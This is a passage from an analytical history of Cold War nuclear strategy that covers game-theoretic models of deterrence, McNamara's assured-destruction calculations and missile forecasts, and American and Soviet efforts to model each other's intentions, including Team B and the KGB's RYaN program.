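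The response to the book that most pleased Schelling came from John Strachey, a former British defence minister writing about disarmament. Strachey admitted that he had always thought of conflict and common interest as separable, and had not understood that both could exist in the same situation. Schelling had thought this was obvious. Strachey's response is good evidence that a concept from game theory could change how an experienced politician thought, without anyone calculating a payoff.

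### Did game theory guide the Cold War?

O'Neill calls game theory's influence on nuclear strategy a myth, though many histories assert it, because hardly anyone can point to a strategic conclusion that someone derived from a game. Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a research group working on nuclear strategy, estimated in 1965 that its reports might fill twenty feet of shelves, but that the pages discussing game theory could be counted on one hand. A survey of 177 strategists outside government found only two mathematicians. Game theory may still have had a less direct influence. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued that the mere existence of a formal theory of conflict encouraged people to expect that reasoning alone could solve nuclear dilemmas.

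Field (2014) argues in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* that game theory would have been a terrible guide. Von Neumann favoured an immediate attack on the Soviet Union, and Field thinks this followed from the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each country's best outcome is to attack while the other waits, followed by both waiting, both attacking, and waiting while the other attacks. Attacking is better whatever the other country does, so two rational, self-interested countries both attack, even though both would prefer that neither did. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union held back for four decades. Laboratory subjects often cooperate in such games too, and Field concludes that deterrence worked because people are not purely rational and self-interested.

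Zagare's reply in *Explaining the Long Peace* (2018) is that Field blames game theory for the faults of one badly chosen game. Field's own source on von Neumann, William Poundstone, doubts that anyone around 1950 saw the superpowers as players in a prisoner's dilemma. O'Neill also cites evidence that von Neumann kept game theory out of his thinking about international affairs.

Zagare's main point is that neither side can retaliate in the prisoner's dilemma. He keeps the same preferences and adds a second move, so a country that waits and is attacked can strike back. It will, because it prefers war to defeat. An attacker can therefore expect war, which it likes less than peace. Peace is now a rational outcome if each side expects the other to wait and to retaliate if attacked, but both sides attacking at once is still an equilibrium.

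He is harder on Schelling, whose account of deterrence started from the game of chicken, in which war is the worst outcome for everyone. In that game, a country that has already been attacked does better not to retaliate. To explain why the threat of retaliation works, Schelling had to assume that leaders are rational when they are being deterred and irrational when they are deterring others, an assumption so flexible that a theorist can use it to explain any behaviour.

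Zagare's logical argument is stronger than Field's. Rational choice does not imply a first strike, and Field can't discredit a whole method on the basis of one game. But showing that peace was a rational outcome does not explain why it occurred, since the same game also allows war. The game also treats a country that is struck first and then retaliates as no worse off than one that attacked at the same moment, although RAND's air-base studies had shown how different those positions could be. Zagare reports that peaceful equilibria survive when each side doubts that the other would or could retaliate, so this objection does not refute his conclusion, but the conclusion's relevance depends on facts about weapons and leaders. He accepts that game models are "empty vessels", that several consistent ones give different answers about the Cold War, and that choosing between them requires evidence.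 He even leaves open the possibility that neither superpower wanted to attack, in which case deterrence had little to do with the peace.

### Powell's models of brinkmanship

The political scientist Robert Powell later turned Schelling's slippery slope into a formal game. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of nuclear attack it will run in order to prevail. Suppose that winning a dispute is worth 10 to a government, backing down is worth 0 and nuclear war is worth −90. Holding out at a 10 per cent risk of war is worth zero on average, the same as backing down, so the government's resolve is 10 per cent. If winning is worth 20, its resolve rises to about 18 per cent. Two countries that can each destroy the other may therefore still differ in bargaining power.

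Under this definition, brinkmanship crises happen only when the balance of resolve is uncertain, a result that is easy to miss in Schelling's prose. If both governments know which is more resolute, the less resolute one knows it will eventually have to back down, so it never starts a contest. Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, found that under such uncertainty the more resolute state may not win, and that greater resolve can even lower a state's chance of winning. A leader who had learned only that crises are contests of resolve would probably expect greater resolve to improve a state's chances.

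These models also left out military strength almost entirely, which Powell acknowledged in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) was largely by assumption. In some real crises, leaders seem to have faced a choice between using more military power and limiting the risk of escalation. When Powell included this trade-off, he found that a challenger uses less military power the more likely the defender is to be the more resolute side. *Threading the Needle* (2025) takes up the same trade-off and argues that conventional threats can coerce a nuclear-armed state if the challenger can succeed militarily without crossing the thresholds it wants to respect.

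Powell's work made "resolve" precise and exposed consequences that were hard to see without mathematics. But it did not give a president a way to judge an opponent's resolve during a crisis, and in a real crisis the example's values of 10, 0 and −90 would be guesses. It also could not show that crises do slip out of control. Powell points out that Schelling offered no systematic evidence for this, and says later research on command systems and accidents supplied much of it.

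## Calculating how much destruction deters

The game theorists had no measurements of how governments valued the outcomes of a nuclear war. Robert McNamara's Pentagon still had to decide how many missiles to buy, so its analysts relied on a more mechanical method, the exchange calculation. It estimates how many of one side's weapons would survive a first strike and how much damage they could do in retaliation. McNamara compared that damage with a standard he called assured destruction, the ability to destroy the Soviet Union as a society even after a surprise attack.

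### From silos to cities

The calculation begins with an attack on missile silos. The lethal radius (LR) is the distance within which an exploding warhead destroys its target. It grows with the warhead's explosive yield and shrinks as the silo becomes harder, meaning better able to withstand blast. The circular error probable (CEP) is the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half the warheads land. The single-shot kill probability (SSPK), the chance that one working warhead destroys one silo, is

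SSPK = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

If the CEP equals the lethal radius, half the warheads land close enough and the SSPK is 0.5. If the CEP is half the lethal radius, the exponent is 4 and a silo has a one in sixteen chance of surviving. The table shows how many of 1,000 silos survive if the attacker aims one warhead at each.

| | All warheads work | 80 per cent work |
|---|---|---|
| CEP equal to lethal radius | 500 | 600 |
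| CEP half the lethal radius | 63 | 250 |

Halving the CEP cuts the number of surviving silos by seven-eighths if every missile works, but by less than three-fifths if only 80 per cent do. At 80 per cent reliability, no improvement in accuracy could bring the number below 200, because a missile that fails leaves its target intact. To get back to about 63, the attacker would need a second warhead for each silo, and the two warheads would have to fail independently.

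Suppose the victim has 250 missiles left, each with a one-megaton warhead (equal to a million tons of TNT), and 80 per cent of them work. It can then deliver 200 warheads against the attacker's cities. This last step looks the easiest because cities and their infrastructure cannot move and the list of targets stays more or less constant (Leitenberg 2026).

The formula is most useful for comparing ways of spending money. *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008), the RAND memoir of the Air Force general Glenn Kent, describes a proposal he assessed to improve Minuteman, the main American land-based missile. The programme office wanted to raise the warhead's yield from 250 to 400 kilotons and reduce the CEP by a factor of 1.2, which together would almost double the number of silos the force could destroy. Kent assessed the two changes separately. Lethal radius grows with the cube root of yield,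 so the larger warhead multiplied the exponent in the formula by 1.37, while the better guidance multiplied it by 1.44. By his figures, the warhead would cost six times as much as the guidance. The Air Force approved the guidance and turned down the warhead, though a later chief of staff approved a new warhead. Kent could compare the two options without knowing how hard Soviet silos were, because hardness affected both equally.

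### McNamara's standard

An assured destruction calculation needs a figure for how much damage is enough to deter. McNamara (1964), in *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, told President Johnson that the question "cannot be answered precisely". He thought it reasonable to assume that killing 25 per cent of the Soviet population, or 55 million people, and destroying more than two-thirds of its industry would end the Soviet Union as a national society. The next table gives U.S. Department of Defense estimates from the same memorandum. They assume a Soviet population of 240 million and a limited number of urban fallout shelters.

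| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Industry destroyed (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 50 |
| 200 | 46 | 65 |
| 400 | 68 | 74 |
| 800 | 94 | 77 |
| 1,600 | 118 | 80 |

By these figures, somewhat fewer than 300 warheads would meet the standard. By the following year, McNamara's analysts were estimating the cost of forces that could deliver the equivalent of 400 one-megaton warheads, or 400 equivalent megatons. Planners used this unit because doubling a warhead's yield less than doubles the area it destroys.

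The estimates show diminishing returns because the target list starts with the largest cities. The effect is very strong for industry. Doubling the attack from 400 to 800 warheads destroys only another 3 per cent of Soviet industry, but it kills another 26 million people, slightly more than the first hundred warheads kill. Whether warheads beyond the first 400 seem nearly useless or only less efficient therefore depends on whether an analyst measures industry or deaths.

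### Where the threshold came from

The memoranda show little sign that McNamara based the threshold on evidence about Soviet leaders. In 1964 he argued that such losses would be "intolerable punishment to any industrialized nation", a claim about industrialized countries in general. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), he wrote that the government "cannot and need not" say precisely how much destruction was required.

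The threshold also kept changing. In November 1963 it was 30 per cent of the population, half of industry, 150 cities and the Soviet government's means of control. A year later the population share had fallen to 25 per cent and the industry share had risen to two-thirds. In 1965 the analysts stopped giving extra weight to war industries, which were concentrated in a few places, and the estimated damage to industry fell for every size of attack. That year's memorandum described an attack that would destroy half of Soviet industry, and McNamara called the ability to carry it out a "completely adequate deterrent". If the two-thirds figure had been based on knowledge of Soviet leaders, the new way of counting industry would have been a reason to deliver more warheads.

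The shape of the damage curve had more influence, and McNamara used it to resist the armed services' requests for more weapons. According to *Hope Springs Eternal* (Milne 2017), a dissertation based on archival records, a 1961 Pentagon study found that Minuteman missiles beyond the first 1,000 would add nothing to retaliation against major Soviet cities. Strategic Air Command had asked for about 2,000 that year, and later asked for 3,000. McNamara proposed 950, but when White House staff repeated his analysis, they found that effectiveness levelled off at about 450. He seems to have accepted their reasoning, but told Kennedy that 950 was the lowest number for which he would "not get murdered" by Congress.

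The government's budget director, Kermit Gordon, made a similar discovery two years later. In *Additional adjustments in the Minuteman program*, Gordon (1963) used one of McNamara's tables to argue for postponing some missiles, which would have saved $571 million in the 1965 budget. Under the "expected" assumptions about American and Soviet capabilities, the United States could kill 115 million Soviet citizens and destroy 57 per cent of Soviet industry without any Minuteman missiles, because it also had bombers and submarines. Under the "pessimistic" assumptions, the same force would kill 40 million, and adding 950 Minutemen would raise that only to 66 million, just short of the threshold. Changing the assumptions therefore changed the result by 75 million deaths, while adding 1,400 missiles changed it by 50 million at most. The Pentagon could use the threshold to justify anything from no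 Minutemen to about a thousand, depending on how pessimistic it chose to be.

McNamara could use the curve to argue for an end to adding weapons. Congress and the services largely determined the level at which he could stop, though the destruction percentages made that level look like a requirement.

Alain Enthoven and his Pentagon colleague K. Wayne Smith defended the standard in their book *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the book, they put it at 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. They openly called it a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense" and accepted by the President, Congress and apparently the public. They added that larger attacks brought sharply diminishing returns for the money. This is a good defence of a budget rule, because somebody had to choose a number and without one the services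 could always ask for more. But public acceptance has no bearing on whether Soviet leaders would be deterred, and the argument from diminishing returns depends on what those leaders cared about. Going from 400 warheads to 800 would have added little if they cared about factories, but a great deal if they cared about people.

### What the analysts knew, estimated and assumed

Some of the inputs were measurements. American officials could count their own missiles, measure yields in nuclear tests and look up the populations of Soviet cities. They also had records of how accurately and reliably their missiles flew on test ranges.

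Other inputs were estimates, many of them about the Soviet Union. In 1964 the Pentagon expected it to have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, and a year later it expected 500 to 800. It estimated the hardness of Soviet silos at 200 to 400 pounds per square inch. Assumptions about how each side would fight mattered even more. Milne describes a 1961 Pentagon analysis of a war in 1963 in which American deaths ranged from 12 million, if the Soviets attacked only military targets and civil defence had improved, to 177 million, if they also attacked cities and civil defence had not improved. When Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) compared government studies for *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), it concluded that they could not be combined into a best estimate of deaths. For a large American attack on a Soviet population that had not evacuated, OTA reported estimates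 of 50 million to 100 million deaths, or 20 to 40 per cent of the population, and the low end of that range only just met the assured destruction standard.

Missile accuracy figures were partly estimates, as the sociologist Donald MacKenzie explained in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance. American crews tested their long-range missiles by firing them west from California into the Pacific, but in a war the missiles would fly north over the Arctic, through a slightly different gravitational field, and in large numbers at short notice. CEP also measures only how widely warheads scatter. If wartime conditions pushed them all off course in the same direction, the center of the cluster would land off target. In the example above, an attack with perfectly reliable warheads and a CEP of half the lethal radius leaves 63 silos. About 190 survive if every warhead also drifts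 by one CEP, and about 590 survive if every warhead drifts by two.

Guidance engineers replied that they understood gravity well enough to correct for it, and they may have been right. MacKenzie found that the people most confident in the figures were those who used them and supported the missile programmes but had not done the measuring. They included many of the people who put CEPs into exchange calculations. The people who produced the figures knew how many judgments went into them and were less sure, and opponents of the programmes were also sceptical.

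Command failure was even harder to include in the formula. A surviving missile is useless if nobody can order its launch. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, argued in *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) that analysts had counted weapons but neglected the headquarters and communications that controlled them, which a much smaller attack could disable. In the example, if orders reach only half of the 250 surviving missiles, the victim delivers 100 warheads instead of 200 and, by the 1964 table, kills 25 million people instead of 46 million, even though the attacker has destroyed no additional missiles.

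Leaving out fire had the opposite effect. Lynn Eden's *Whole World on Fire* (2004) examined why American war planners spent decades calculating damage from blast alone, although fire had devastated Hiroshima and Nagasaki. She argued that mass fires from modern weapons would often do far more damage than blast. The planners considered fire too unpredictable because it depends on weather and on what there is to burn. Eden thought the main reason was organisational. The wartime air force had studied blast because it wanted to destroy particular factories. After the war its successors funded more research on blast and built their methods on it, and their ignorance of fire then seemed to confirm that nobody could predict it. Her evidence is about the methods used to plan attacks, but if the assured destruction tables also left out fire, a force that just met the standard on paper would have exceeded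 it.

The 1960s calculations also predate research on nuclear winter. In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues argued that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to chill much of the world. Scientists still dispute how severe the effect would be. If it were severe, an attacker's own population would suffer even if the victim never retaliated. Perkovich, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that governments preoccupied with how much is enough should more urgently ask "How much is too much?"

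McNamara acknowledged the uncertainty about wartime performance, writing in 1964 that very little was known about the conditions a nuclear war would create and that tests could reduce this uncertainty only up to a point. In 1965 his staff calculated what it would cost to make up for missiles that performed worse than expected. Insuring against a fall to 20 per cent of expected effectiveness with extra missiles would cost fifteen times as much as insuring against a fall to 80 per cent. The President could see from this sensitivity analysis what additional caution would cost.

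The central assumption was that a given amount of damage would deter. An analyst could vary the amount and work out how many missiles each one required, but this would not show how much damage was enough. The absence of a Soviet attack does not show it either, since it is equally consistent with leaders who would have been deterred by losing one city. By 1966 McNamara was nonetheless more definite, writing in *Recommended FY68–72 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* that the ability to inflict a certain level of damage "will deter" a deliberate Soviet attack. Censors have removed the level from the published text.

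Other officials had used different figures. In 1962 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that losing about 10 per cent of the population would probably destroy either country's will and capability to resist. McNamara refused to call the loss of 27 per cent of Americans acceptable, even in a war fought under the best conditions. Keith Payne criticised the method for answering the question of how much destruction deters with "apparent mathematical precision" (Payne 2012). His later paper *Why Do US Nuclear Force Numbers Matter for Deterrence?* (Payne 2016) collects examples, including a 2010 assessment by Air Force personnel that 311 weapons would be more than adequate, a figure more precise than anything known about the leaders the weapons are supposed to deter.

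It is also unclear whether leaders would make this calculation in a crisis. *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, a RAND report (Davis, 1989), worked through scenarios in which a national leader might plausibly order a first strike. Most of them involved desperation and fatalism. A leader convinced that the enemy was about to attack might strike first despite terrible retaliation, because he expected the destruction anyway. For this reason, Davis thought analysts gave exchange calculations too much weight. He proposed models of human decision-making instead, but acknowledged that nobody could validate those empirically either.

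### Kent's damage-limiting study

Glenn Kent's 1964 study, the source of the anti-missile game that O'Neill praised, influenced policy more than most such calculations. It did not depend on a theory of what deters. Kent asked how much the United States would have to spend to save a given share of its population, and how much the Soviet Union would have to spend to undo that effort.

His team used census data to draw circles around the most valuable parts of the country, each with a radius of about five miles, roughly the lethal radius of a one-megaton bomb. The first two were in Manhattan. Imaginary Soviet planners aimed each missile where it would destroy the most, and changed their aim whenever the Americans changed their defences. The team then divided American spending among five kinds of protection until an extra dollar saved the same number of people in each. Keeping 70 per cent of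 the population alive against one particular attack cost $28 billion. That included $12.8 billion for missile defence and $5.2 billion for civil defence, with the rest going to attacks on Soviet missiles, anti-submarine forces and bomber defence.

The published report put the American cost at 0.8 times the Soviet cost for 70 per cent survival, which favoured the defender, and at 1.7 times for 90 per cent. But the team had converted Soviet costs at the official exchange rate between the rouble and the dollar. When they assumed instead that missiles cost the Soviet Union about as much as they cost the United States, the ratios became roughly 2 and 6. McNamara saw the revised figures. Under both assumptions, the United States would have to spend more than the Soviet Union to reach 90 per cent survival, but the conclusion that it would also have to spend more to reach 70 per cent depended on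 an estimate of Soviet prices.

An argument over the study's inputs shows how institutional interests could influence estimates. The Air Force's representative, a general, wanted enough missiles to aim two warheads at each Soviet silo, and insisted that one warhead had a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target. Kent had used 60 per cent. He pointed out that the higher figure undermined the general's case, because a second warhead would then add only 9 percentage points, compared with 24 under his own assumption. The general complained to the Air Force's chief of staff, Curtis LeMay, who called a meeting and began by saying he meant to demote Kent to colonel. By Kent's account, LeMay saw the flaw in the general's argument and left the room.

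McNamara concluded from the study that the United States would probably lose a race to limit damage and should avoid it. Critics would say that 70 per cent survival meant 60 million dead. Rather than race, McNamara wanted to negotiate a treaty restricting nationwide defences. Kent wrongly recalls that limiting damage then disappeared from the Pentagon's stated objectives for 1964. McNamara named it as one of two objectives in his memorandum of that December, but he also wrote that if the United States tried to protect 80 per cent or more of its people, the Soviet Union could frustrate the attempt for substantially less than the United States would spend.

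The following year's figures applied the same reasoning to a missile defence system. For $28.1 billion, a programme that included defences for 20 cities would reduce American deaths in a Soviet first strike in 1975 from at least 130 million to 80–95 million. If the Soviet Union responded with a much larger missile force, similar defences would leave 105–110 million dead. McNamara turned down the Army's request to deploy the system in full. He needed only to recognise that Soviet leaders could afford this response, not to predict that they would choose it.

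## Modelling the Soviet adversary

McNamara's case against a missile defence system did not require predicting what Soviet leaders would do, but most other analyses did. RAND's case for aircraft shelters, for instance, had depended on a forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. In 1961 American officials learned that it had hardly any.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, fifteen months before the United States did. Americans began to fear a "missile gap", a Soviet lead large enough for a strike to destroy most American bombers on the ground. In 1957, intelligence analysts forecast that the Soviet Union would have 1,000 delivery vehicles by mid-1961, according to historian Kyle Balzer's essay *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* in The Strategy Bridge.

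By 1960 the forecasts were lower, but the agencies still disagreed by a factor of four. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), an intelligence memorandum, lists how many missiles each agency had expected the Soviet Union to have on launchers.

| Forecast made in 1960 by | For mid-1961 | For mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

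In September 1961, with much better evidence, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers (*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). Even the Army and Navy had forecast at least twice that many.

Histories often give a lower number. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* that the Soviet Union had "exactly four" missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, repeats his figure. Ellsberg may have counted only the missiles the Americans had observed. The United States was ahead by either count.

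The forecasters had inferred what the Soviet Union would do from what it could do. It had a working missile and, they thought, the factories to build hundreds. RAND had shown how vulnerable American bombers were. The forecasters were sure that a government bent on world conquest would take this opportunity, so they expected it to start building. In a 1961 memorandum, also published by the Office of the Historian, intelligence officials traced their high figures to a belief that the Soviets had been deploying their first missiles at a "relatively steady" rate. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that he was turning out missiles "like sausages".

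Ellsberg thought the new estimate had practically disproved the premise that the Soviet Union was pursuing world conquest like Hitler, because it showed that the Soviets had passed up their only chance to gain a disarming lead in missiles. But his inference has a similar weakness to the one it replaced, since an aggressive government with a bad missile might also have built very few. Balzer (2024), in *Knowing Your Enemy*, points out that the first Soviet intercontinental missile was so unsatisfactory that the government had to cut the programme short and put the resources into shorter-range missiles. The September estimate also confirmed what the agencies had believed about Soviet medium-range missiles, which could reach Western Europe.

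*Are you really in a race?* argues that the mistaken fear of a missile gap brought the American build-up forward by about five years. That claim is a guess about what would have happened without the fear. It is easier to establish that the build-up continued after the fear had lost its basis, when McNamara was judging it by the standard of assured destruction instead.

### Mirror imaging and the worst case

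Mirror imaging means assuming that an adversary reasons and values outcomes as the analyst does. In 1955 American estimators forecast that the Soviet Union would have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960. The estimators expected the Soviet Union to want such aircraft because the United States relied on them, although the Soviet Union had little experience of long-range bombing. It built only 93 M-4 bombers. The historian Lawrence Freedman, whom Balzer quotes, found that estimators often resolved ambiguities with "the American analogue". For example, they extrapolated from American industry to predict that Soviet factories would make 500 missiles a year.

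An analyst making a worst-case assumption credits the enemy with the most dangerous forces that the evidence allows, usually knowing that the truth is probably milder. Any errors are then overestimates of the enemy's strength, and a government can calculate what its caution costs, as McNamara's staff did when they priced insurance against unreliable missiles. Mirror imaging, by contrast, can lead to overestimates or underestimates, and the analyst may not notice making an assumption.

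McNamara underestimated the Soviet buildup, the opposite of the bomber estimators' error. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 he considered nuclear superiority useless and a waste of money, and Balzer argues that he assumed Soviet leaders had reached the same conclusion. In 1965 he told an interviewer that the Soviets had decided they had lost the race in numbers and were no longer trying to compete. He had some reason to think so, since the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) reported no evidence that the Soviet Union was trying to match American numbers, let alone exceed them. The United States stopped at 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and 656 on submarines, but by 1975 the Soviet Union had 1,572 and 815.

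In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter challenged the belief that Americans always exaggerated the Soviet threat. He compared the Pentagon's forecasts from 1962 onwards with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that they had usually been too low. The CIA's official history, *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, also found that estimates in the 1960s tended to be too low, and that they were less accurate for several years ahead than for the near term. It blames analysts for failing to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American deployments. Wohlstetter's comparison began just after the missile gap disappeared, so it doesn't show that forecasts were too low throughout the Cold War. The missile gap had been an overestimate, and because the errors ran in both directions, a planner could not correct the estimates simply by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

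### Attempts to understand Soviet thinking

Some RAND staff had long tried to find out how Soviet leaders thought. In *The Operational Code of the Politburo* (1951), the social scientist Nathan Leites searched the writings of Lenin and Stalin for the rules Soviet leaders acted by, such as avoiding adventures and retreating before a stronger enemy. Such work remained a specialty. In *How to Think About Soviet Military Doctrine*, Lambeth recalled that for most of two decades only a small group of experts on the Soviet Union had studied its military doctrine.

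Andrew Marshall, who joined RAND in 1949, studied the Soviet military through its organisations and their budgets. He and his colleague Joseph Loftus examined long-term trends in Soviet military spending. Unlike the United States, the Soviet Union had a separate air defence service, and until the early 1960s it spent more on air defence than on long-range nuclear forces. The Soviet army, which controlled the long-range missiles until 1960, was mainly interested in a war in Europe. The German invasion of 1941 had left Soviet leaders preoccupied with an attack from the west. James Schlesinger, a RAND colleague who became Secretary of Defense in 1973, concluded that these organisations, the memory of the invasion and a weak economy explained the Soviet arsenal better than Robert McNamara's picture of an opponent who shrewdly countered every American move.

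Schlesinger also wanted limited nuclear options, which were plans for striking a few targets at a time so that a nuclear war might stop short of total destruction. These plans would work only if Soviet leaders also held back. In *The Soviet Strategic Culture* (1977), a RAND report, Jack Snyder questioned whether they would. He coined the term "strategic culture" for the lasting beliefs and habits that shape how a country's leaders and military think about force. He argued that American ideas of mutual restraint conflicted with deeply rooted Soviet beliefs, so Soviet leaders might not follow them. He cautioned that the evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, that even deep beliefs can slowly change, and that in a crisis the situation might matter as much as doctrine.

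The British scholar Ken Booth warned in *Strategy and Ethnocentrism* (1979) that strategists everywhere tend to see other nations through their own culture. Colin Gray wrote of "national styles" and thought that analysts could understand the Soviet style through history, geography and anthropology.

The main difficulty is that "culture" can explain almost anything after the event. The memory of 1941 can explain both why the Soviet Union built few intercontinental missiles in the 1950s, when its leaders were worried about Europe, and why it built so many after 1965, when they were determined never to be weak again. NSI's *strategic culture literature review* attributes part of the problem to the definition, because if strategic culture includes a country's strategic behaviour, it can't also explain that behaviour. Snyder's definition included "patterns of habitual behavior". Marshall's approach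 is less open to this objection because outsiders can check who controls a missile force and what it costs, but he and his colleagues also worked out much of their explanation after the forces existed.

Gray admitted some of this in *Out of the Wilderness*, a later defence of strategic culture published by the National Institute for Public Policy. He still called the concept "vitally important", but conceded that competing interests negotiate official decisions, which dilutes culture's influence. He also complained that the concept loses its appeal when theorists drag it into a "methodological swamp". But anyone forecasting an adversary's behaviour will find it hard to avoid asking what evidence would count against a cultural explanation.

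### Team B and the Soviet witnesses

In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, write a rival estimate of Soviet strategic aims from the intelligence its own analysts used. The panel, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, accused those analysts of mirror imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. It concluded that Soviet leaders wanted superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. When it found no sign that the Soviet Union had deployed a new way of detecting submarines, it suggested that a system might be in use anyway. Team B was right that Soviet leaders need not think like Americans, but that didn't show how they did think, and the panel assumed something close to the worst case.

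Evidence from the Soviet side became available as the Soviet Union was collapsing. John Hines and colleagues at BDM, a Pentagon contractor, interviewed former Soviet officers, military analysts and weapons officials. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) compares their testimony with declassified American estimates and interviews with American officials. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reproduces the study and summarises its findings.

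The witnesses contradicted Pipes on the main point. They described a 1968 Defence Ministry study that found the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. In a 1972 exercise, Soviet leaders were told that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens and destroy 85 per cent of industry. A general who was present recalled that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, trembled when asked to push a button and wanted to be sure it was only an exercise. BDM's researchers concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how far Soviet leaders were already deterred.

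Team B was right on some points. The witnesses said that the Soviet Union had sought superiority, particularly in intercontinental missiles. They said it had also kept the option of striking first if an American attack seemed imminent, until Brezhnev renounced that option in 1980. American officials had come to play down the possibility of such a strike, and the BDM researchers thought this could have badly misled the officials in a crisis.

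The evidence also supports McNamara more than Balzer allows. Balzer quotes a Russian official who attributed the missile build-up to an "internal arms race" among Soviet weapons makers, and BDM's researchers agreed that industry had supplied more weapons than the armed forces asked for. But witnesses also said that the Soviet Union had sought superiority because it thought the United States was trying to keep its lead. This is at least partly the action and reaction McNamara described, though it was slower than he imagined and American restraint did not stop it.

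Almost all the witnesses said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. They based this partly on satellite photographs showing that American missile silos were poorly protected and close together. Soviet commanders inferred that missiles so unlikely to survive an attack must be meant for use before one. American forecasters had once read intentions into Soviet factories in much the same way. American officials regarded the heavy Soviet land-based missiles as destabilising, but the witnesses said the Soviet Union built them because they were cheaper to make and its geography made submarines hard to deploy.

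The interviews also bear on Snyder's argument. Soviet officers had considered proportionate replies to a limited American strike, but doubted that a nuclear war could stay limited for long. Schlesinger, whom BDM also interviewed, thought this doubt helped his case, because leaders who expected any limited strike to lead to all-out war would be more strongly deterred. He may have been right about deterrence, but if it had failed, the same belief would have made carrying out the plan more dangerous, which was the problem Snyder had raised.

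This testimony comes from memory, and the people who gave it had an interest in how history would judge them. Former officers had an obvious motive to blame industrialists for the arms race and to call their own plans defensive. Marshall, whose Pentagon office had sponsored the study, was not persuaded that industry had played so large a part in setting force levels. The researchers acknowledged that memories are selective, but argued that written records rarely explain why someone made a decision.

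### The KGB's model of the United States

The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, also built a model of its adversary, a computer program that it developed in the mid-1970s and began running in 1979. The program became part of RYaN, a warning effort named after the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The main account is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review declassified in 2015.

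The program combined 40,000 weighted items of data on military, political and economic strength. The weights reportedly reflected what the Soviets thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees fed in new data, and the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, reportedly received results once a month. The model scored Soviet power relative to American power, which was set at 100. The KGB's experts considered the Soviet Union safe from an American first strike at 60, though they wanted a margin of 10 more points, and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45.

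Because the American score was fixed, the Soviet score would fall whenever the Soviet economy grew more slowly than the American one. A few bad years for the Soviet economy could therefore bring the warning closer to its critical level even if the United States did nothing hostile.

The KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. They had some evidence against this, since American officials in the early 1960s were "highly confident" that they could destroy the Soviet nuclear force in a first strike, according to The Strategy Bridge, and did not try. A score of 45 could at best measure relative power, and the KGB had no comparable measure of whether an American president wanted a war.

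Nobody knows how much the score mattered. The Board cited a report that the Soviet Union would attack within weeks if its score fell below 40, but found no sign that the Politburo had made plans based on the model. The Board suspected that Soviet leaders, most of whom had trained as engineers, found such a calculation persuasive.

The KGB also ordered its officers abroad to look for signs of an attack. The CIA (1997) connects this fear of attack to memories of 1941, and notes that the KGB abandoned its usual caution in collecting the evidence. The Soviets also made worst-case assumptions about the Pershing II missiles that the United States began deploying in West Germany in late 1983. The missiles had a range of 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow. Warsaw Pact sources put their range at 2,500 kilometres, which by Soviet calculations left Moscow about eight minutes' warning.

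American policy had added to Soviet fears. In the 1970s Schlesinger and Marshall had favoured accurate missiles partly because they expected frightened Soviet leaders to waste money on defences. Balzer treats this as a successful use of knowledge about the enemy. But the Board found that the Soviets took the new accurate missiles as evidence that the United States was preparing a first-strike force. Knowing what an adversary fears can help a government reassure it or frighten it, and it was risky to frighten a government that might strike first if it expected an attack.

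In November 1983 NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on alert. American intelligence agencies nevertheless declared twice in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict and that their talk of war was propaganda. Robert McFarlane, President Reagan's national security adviser, found it hard to believe that the Soviets could fear an American attack, because he knew the idea was preposterous. He was mirror imaging, assuming that Soviet leaders could see American intentions as clearly as he could.

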